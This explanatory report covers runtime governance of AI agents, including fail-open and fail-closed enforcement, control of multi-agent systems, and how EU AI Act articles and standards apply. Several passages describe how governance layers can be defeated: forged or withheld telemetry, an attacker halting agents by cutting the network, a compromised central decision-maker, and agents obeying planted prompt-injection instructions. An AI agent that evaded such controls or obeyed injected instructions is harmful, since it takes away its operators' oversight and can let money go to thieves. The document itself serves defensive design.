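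*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) measured this trade-off under attack. When attackers forged telemetry, 18.4% of attacks got through a system that failed open and 1.3% got through one that failed closed, but failing closed reduced availability by 8.2%. When attackers withheld telemetry, 7.7% of attacks got through in both modes, and failing closed reduced availability by 11.5%. A company should therefore find out which attacks failing closed would stop before accepting the lost availability.

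Failing closed also gives an attacker a way to halt a company's agents. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) points out that someone who cuts the network connection to the governing system could keep every agent in the affected area idle. It recommends backup connections and a second site that can take over.

Another remedy is to fail closed only where a wrong action would be serious. In *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), if a check takes too long, the system blocks a high-risk action and opens an urgent case for review. A lower-risk action may go ahead if the system logs it and alerts someone. Repeated failures switch the whole deployment to a restricted mode.

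Oathpost lets a company choose whether each agent role fails open or closed. If a role fails open, the agent's software records that it is proceeding without a decision before it acts. Shaw warns that failing open is the default even for roles whose rules the system normally enforces. If a company forgot to change the setting, a payments agent's limits would stop applying during an outage.

Blocking an agent's new actions doesn't show whether an action already under way succeeded. Suppose the agent sends a payment to a supplier and the bank's reply never arrives. The supplier may be paid twice if the agent tries another payment provider, or not at all if it stops.

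*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) tested this kind of choice with simulated faults:

| Fault | Retry every time | Stop every time | Proposed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service clearly refused | – | Completed 0 of 50 tasks | Completed all 50, once each |
| The action succeeded but the reply was lost | Completed all 50, but every one twice | – | Stopped and reported uncertainty |
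| The request failed before having any effect | Completed all 50 safely | – | Did not complete any immediately |

The proposed system could not distinguish the last two cases, so it stopped in both. Stopping is the right choice for payments, even though it delays some that would have been safe to retry. A bank that recognises a repeated request and pays only once would remove much of the problem.

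### Stopping one agent can harm others

Controlling one agent can damage the coordination that keeps a group of agents' behaviour acceptable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that the governing system stops partway through its work. Suppose the agent has bought €10 million of shares and is about to make an offsetting trade, called a hedge, to limit the bank's losses if the price falls. If the system stops it before the hedge and the price drops by 3%, the bank loses €300,000. Stopping an agent that monitors risk could similarly disrupt supervision of a whole trading desk.

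Planning intervention, the second of MI9's containment levels, would let the agent complete the hedge, but also any trades an attacker had chosen. It would be safer to check both trades before allowing the first, and to authorize a person or another agent to complete the hedge if the original agent has to stop. Qin and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their robot system, which fails closed by default, may cause failures in time-critical work.

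Wang and colleagues would rather miss an occasional violation than halt legitimate work by mistake, which they think often does more harm. That preference may suit a trading desk with an open position, but it is a poor default for supplier payments, where a short delay usually does little harm and the company may never recover money sent to a thief.

### Waiting for shared facts

The shared ledger creates a conflict between accuracy and speed. Suppose two payments agents share a budget with €10,000 left, and each proposes to pay €8,000 at the same moment. If both read the ledger before either payment updates it, the system allows both and the agents overspend by €6,000. With strict consistency, the second agent has to wait until the first payment is in the ledger, and the system then refuses the second payment.

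Kaptein and colleagues think that most policies can tolerate a ledger that is briefly out of date, but that the most sensitive information barriers may need strict consistency. The spending total needs it too. Only a few facts do, so the delay it adds should be manageable.

Where the decision is made also affects speed. Tallam wants the policy engine to run next to each agent, since a network trip for every check would slow the agent down. But a local engine has to either use its own copy of the shared facts, which may be out of date, or make the network trip anyway. One way to avoid this is to divide the budget in advance. If each agent had its own €5,000, neither would have to wait for the other, but the system would refuse an €8,000 invoice even though the company could afford it.

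### Each new rule blocks some useful work

Adding a rule can raise the combined score but never lower it, so each new rule may block work that the existing rules would have allowed. Yes-or-no rules have the same effect. If 20 rules each wrongly stopped 1% of harmless tasks, independently of one another, together they would stop about 18%.

When a rule blocks harmless work, the team that added it usually doesn't deal with the consequences. A compliance team gets the blame if a fraudulent payment goes through, but the accounts department deals with the suppliers when a rule delays legitimate payments. The company could report to each team the harmless work its rules block. Kaptein and colleagues note that companies still lack good tools for finding combinations of rules that block too much.

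### One decision-maker or several?

The best argument for a single decision-maker, and the one behind Tallam's five-plane design, is that it can use all the context and leaves one record of each decision.

But an attacker who took over this decision-maker would control every decision, which Tallam acknowledges would be catastrophic. The proposed defence is that decisions are reproducible, so an auditor who repeats them could find any that don't follow from the recorded policy. This works only if the attacker can't also alter the record, and only after the event, when the money may be gone. If the attacker changed the policy or supplied false facts, the auditor could still reproduce the decisions exactly.

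Separate decision-makers limit the damage that one compromised component can do. Oswal and Cadeddu also argue that the requirements fail in different ways, and that a design that merges them inherits the worst failure of each. But separation causes more interruptions. Suppose two independent checks must both approve a payment, and each allows 1% of forbidden payments and refuses 1% of legitimate ones. Together they would allow only 0.01% of forbidden payments but refuse almost 2% of legitimate ones. An outage in either system could also stop the company's payments.

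A second check adds less security if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Oathpost evaluates every policy with two different programs and gives no answer if they disagree. This can catch a fault in one program, but both use the same policy, so neither would detect a payment limit that was set too high.

A single decision-maker can do more damage if an attacker controls it, but separate ones are more likely to miss a violation that is visible only when their facts are combined. For most actions, a single decision made with full context seems better. For actions it can't reverse, the company should add an independent check that can refuse the action but never authorise it. For the payments agent, this could be a daily limit that the bank enforces and the governing system can't change.

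### Which requirements can a company relax?

Unlike the payments agent, an agent that answers employees' questions about the staff handbook can only search the handbook and display an answer.

| Requirement | Handbook agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Listed, with an owner | Listed, with regular searches for unlisted copies |
| Identity | A service account that can only read the handbook | A short-lived credential linked to the person who requested the payment |
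| Context | A fixed list of two tools | The invoice, payee, amount and source of the account number |
| Coordination | None | A strictly consistent spending total |
| Enforcement | A check in the agent's own code | An outside check, with the bank password kept from the agent |
| Human approval | None | New payees and unusually large amounts |
| During an outage | Keeps answering and logs the gap | Stops, while a person handles urgent payments |
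| Record | An ordinary log | A decision saved before each payment and compared with the bank's records |
| Component changes | A new review if it gets another tool | A check of its components before payments |

Oswal and Cadeddu accept simple checks in the agent's own process when the agent's actions are few and fixed, it runs in a single trusted environment with no outside parties, and no outsider will need to be convinced. The table follows these conditions.

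The handbook agent meets all three conditions. The payments agent may meet the first, since making a payment could be its only action. But it pays outsiders, and a supplier or auditor may later dispute what happened.

The conditions should also include how much damage a mistake could do. An agent whose only job is to delete old payroll files might meet the other three conditions, but a fault in its code could both delete the wrong files and disable the check. The company should use an outside check unless it can easily undo the agent's mistakes.

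According to Oswal and Cadeddu, connecting an agent to a governing system takes several times as much code as leaving it unconnected, but the company can reuse most of that code for later agents. A company that already governs its payments agent could therefore add the handbook agent with fairly little new code, although an outage of the shared governing system might then stop both agents.

The lighter requirements are safe only while the handbook agent stays as it is. If someone lets it email answers to job applicants, those outsiders may dispute what it told them, so the company will have to choose its requirements again.

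## What do laws and official standards require?

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law that bears on running agents, although it wasn't written with them in mind. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate category. The Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover them, so the duties that apply to an agent depend on its purpose, as with any other AI system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

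### Which agents have duties, and from when

The duties most relevant to running agents apply only to high-risk systems, which either have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III or form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, under Annex I. Annex III includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy, so a bank's loan agent would be high-risk. The report agent that emails partners probably wouldn't be. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Act imposes no obligations on systems outside its risk categories, and an estimate from when the law was proposed put these at 85% of all AI systems. If the report agent leaked customer records, the company would be held responsible mainly under data protection law.

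An agent's purpose can change without anyone deciding to change it. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep" in financial services, where companies introduce agents to support decisions and then gradually relax the confirmation requirements. In the same way, an assistant that a bank introduced to answer questions about its loans could end up assessing applicants. The bank would then be running a high-risk system but still governing it as a tool for answering questions.

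*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. One stated reason is that technical standards were late. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms. Papers from early 2026, including the one by Kaptein and colleagues, give the outdated start date of August 2026.

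The Omnibus also exempts most older systems from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. For example, a loan agent that a private bank launches in November 2027 would be exempt until such a change. A conventional program might go years without one, but an agent's model, prompt and tools can all change within a month, and it isn't obvious which of these changes would count as significant.

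The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes many robots, out of the group of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Risk management and testing

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a risk management process that continues throughout a system's life. The provider must run this process. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and update its analysis with data from real use. The remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. The provider must also test the system before release, using metrics and probabilistic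 thresholds that it set beforehand.

Kaptein and colleagues argue that their policy engine puts this article into practice because it continually compares agents' violation scores with a risk budget. The article's text supports only part of this claim. The budget is a single total, so a loan agent could stay within it even if all its violations harmed the same small group of applicants. The budget also counts breaches of company policy that have nothing to do with health, safety or rights, such as a leaked price list. Uncalibrated scores are also a poor basis for probabilistic thresholds. The engine's log would still be useful for the regular reviews the article requires.

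Article 9 requires tests to ensure that a system performs "consistently" for its purpose, but an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task. The sensible reading is that only the results must be consistent, though the article is unclear on this point.

It is clearer what the provider has to test. Liu notes that what the Act calls an "AI system" is roughly the model, harness and application together. Liu also cites WildClawBench, a benchmark in which changing only the harness can change the results on the same tasks. A bank that replaced its loan agent's harness would therefore have good reason to repeat its tests, even if it kept the same model.

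### Logs

*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, such as a loan agent, it doesn't mention tool calls, policy versions or approvals. It doesn't require signatures or hash chains either, so an outsider may still have to take a compliant log on trust.

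A European standard is supposed to supply the detail. CEN, the European standards body, sent a draft of its *AI trustworthiness framework* out for comment in May 2026. The draft still leaves the provider to determine how much traceability its system needs, but it does define the aim, which is that an authority or the provider should be able to verify from the logs that the system operated like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose.

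Parts of the draft suit agents well. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute that harm. The definition of an event also includes an expected change that doesn't happen, which would cover a manager's approval that never arrives. However, the examples that introduce the concept, such as sensor readings and processor use, fit a factory better than an agent. A provider may have to decide for itself that every tool call belongs in the log.

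### Human oversight

*Article 14* requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency called automation bias
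- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. Its closest requirement covers remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Kaptein and colleagues warn that sending every agent action to a human would satisfy the wording of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. They are right about the purpose, because reviewers often approve dangerous requests, but a company that depended on such approvals would have a weak case on the wording too. Someone who approves hundreds of requests an hour isn't overseeing the agent "effectively", as the article requires, and the article specifically mentions over-reliance.

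A regulator might still struggle to prove this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. A bank could get some evidence by adding deliberately wrong decisions to the loan agent's output and counting how many its staff catch. If they caught few, their approvals would provide little assurance. A high catch rate would be less informative if the staff knew about the test.

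The provider also has to interpret the stop button requirement by working out what a safe state is for each task. A kill switch could stop the loan agent cleanly between two applications, but stopping the trading agent before it makes its hedge would not leave it in a safe state. Reversal has similar limits, since the applicant may have lost the house by the time the bank overturns a wrongful mortgage refusal.

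### Robustness and security

*Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by interactions with people or other systems. They must also resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses.

Article 15 mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but not prompt injection by name. Kaptein and colleagues treat prompt injection as covered, which seems right because planted instructions are inputs that an outsider designed to mislead the model. But the article sets no maximum rate of successful attacks and requires only solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A provider whose loan agent obeys 1% of planted instructions would have to argue that this rate is low enough.

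Article 15 also does not say what should happen when the governing system fails. It allows backup or fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed, which stops the agent, the only acceptable default where regulation requires governance guarantees. This is easy to accept for a loan agent, because applicants can wait. But stopping an agent that monitors hospital patients could be more dangerous than letting it run, and a backup would be the better way to meet the same duty.

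### The company that uses the agent

*Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. It must also tell people when a high-risk system is making or helping to make decisions about them.

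If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This duty nearly requires some of the technical measures described earlier, because a bank can't reliably suspend its loan agent unless it can find and stop every running copy. The article doesn't specify how to do this.

The division between provider and deployer is based on one organisation supplying a system and another using it. A bank that buys a finished loan agent is its deployer, but a bank that combines a rented model with an open-source harness and its own tools is probably also the provider and has both sets of duties. The phrase "under their control" also matters because the vendor may hold much of the log when an agent runs on its platform, so the bank should secure access to that log in its contract.

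Banks that comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law also fulfil the Act's general monitoring duty.

### Does a runtime governance layer amount to compliance?

Kaptein and colleagues write that the Act's requirements "map naturally" onto their framework, which they designed with the Act in mind. They acknowledge that the mapping requires interpretation and that a claim of compliance isn't credible without calibration and operational data. Their ties to Kyvvu are a reason to examine the mapping more closely.

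It works best for logs and interventions, where the engine produces something the Act clearly requires, and less well for documentation. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the engine's registration checks directly address the documentation duty, but these checks can only confirm that someone filled in the fields. If the bank registered its loan agent as a low-risk "customer assistant", the agent would still pass the checks and start.

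The engine can't perform other duties at all, such as testing the agent before release, training the overseers or writing the instructions for use. The agent can also treat people unfairly even when the engine enforces every rule correctly, as in Marín and Chaudhary's loan example.

Such an engine is not always necessary either. A high-risk system with a few fixed actions might meet the same duties with an ordinary log, a stop button and well-trained staff. A runtime governance layer is therefore best seen as one way to produce some of the evidence the Act requires.

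### What the standards add

Harmonised standards can give a provider more certainty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that follows such a standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission has approved the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The authorities then have to show that the system doesn't comply.

These standards are late. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published, but the standards for risk management, logging and human oversight as still in development. CEN plans to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the loan agent's duties begin, and the Commission must then review it.

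Many companies already know ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, so an existing certificate won't be enough to meet that requirement. Koch adds that an organisation can satisfy this kind of framework while its agents still lack meaningful runtime controls.

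American guidance has the same gap. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Joshi and colleagues point out that it specifies what enforcement should achieve but not how to achieve it. In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative and published a draft on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The draft comes closer to describing an enforcement mechanism, since a system can check an identity before it allows an action, but it isn't binding.

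According to Joshi and colleagues, US bank regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote, but makes each bank responsible for governing whatever the guidance doesn't cover.

Security agencies have been more specific. Joshi and colleagues cite a joint advisory from US and allied agencies that recommends evaluating policy at every invocation, not just when the agent starts. The advisory specifies when to check but leaves the content of the rules to each organisation. Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends limiting agents' access to tools and data and requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, but it also leaves companies to decide which tools and which checkpoints.

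### Laws about developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

None of these duties involves checking an agent's action before it happens. A published framework describes how a developer manages risk in general, and an incident report comes after something has gone wrong. An auditor could find that a developer had followed its framework even though a bank's agent running on that developer's model had sent money to a thief. The laws could still help indirectly, for example if an incident report led a developer to fix a weakness that many companies' agents shared.

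### From an objective to a rule

Companies therefore have to write most of the rules themselves. Koch proposes that they first restate each objective as a control with seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

The table applies this to Koch's example of a company that wants only approved vendors to receive purchase orders.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The purchasing agent |
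| x | Type of action | Creating a purchase order |
| r | Resource or outside effect | The vendor's record |
| φ | Condition | The vendor is on the approved list |
| δ | Decision | Allow or deny |
| ε | Evidence | A signed record of the decision |
| o | Accountable owner | The procurement department |

This translation works because someone has already made the difficult judgment, which vendors to approve, and a machine only has to consult the list.

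Article 14 is harder to translate. Suppose the bank writes a rule that the loan agent may refuse an applicant only if a trained employee has approved the refusal. The rule has a clear action, condition and owner, and the governing system can enforce it every time. But it replaces "effectively overseen" with "approved", so the bank could follow it even if its employees approved every refusal without reading it. Koch's test for this is policy fidelity, which is whether a control keeps the meaning of the original objective or narrows it into a misleading shortcut.

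Adding conditions to the rule, such as a minimum reading time, would only produce another shortcut. The bank would do better to split the objective. The governing system can hold the refusals that most need human judgment and limit how many each employee receives in an hour. The bank can use a separate process to measure how many planted errors its employees catch, and a named manager can decide whether that is good enough.

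That decision may not last, because the Omnibus provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15 and 26, and the Commission could interpret "effectively" differently. If the bank records which article each rule is meant to satisfy and how it interpreted the wording, it will know which rules to change.
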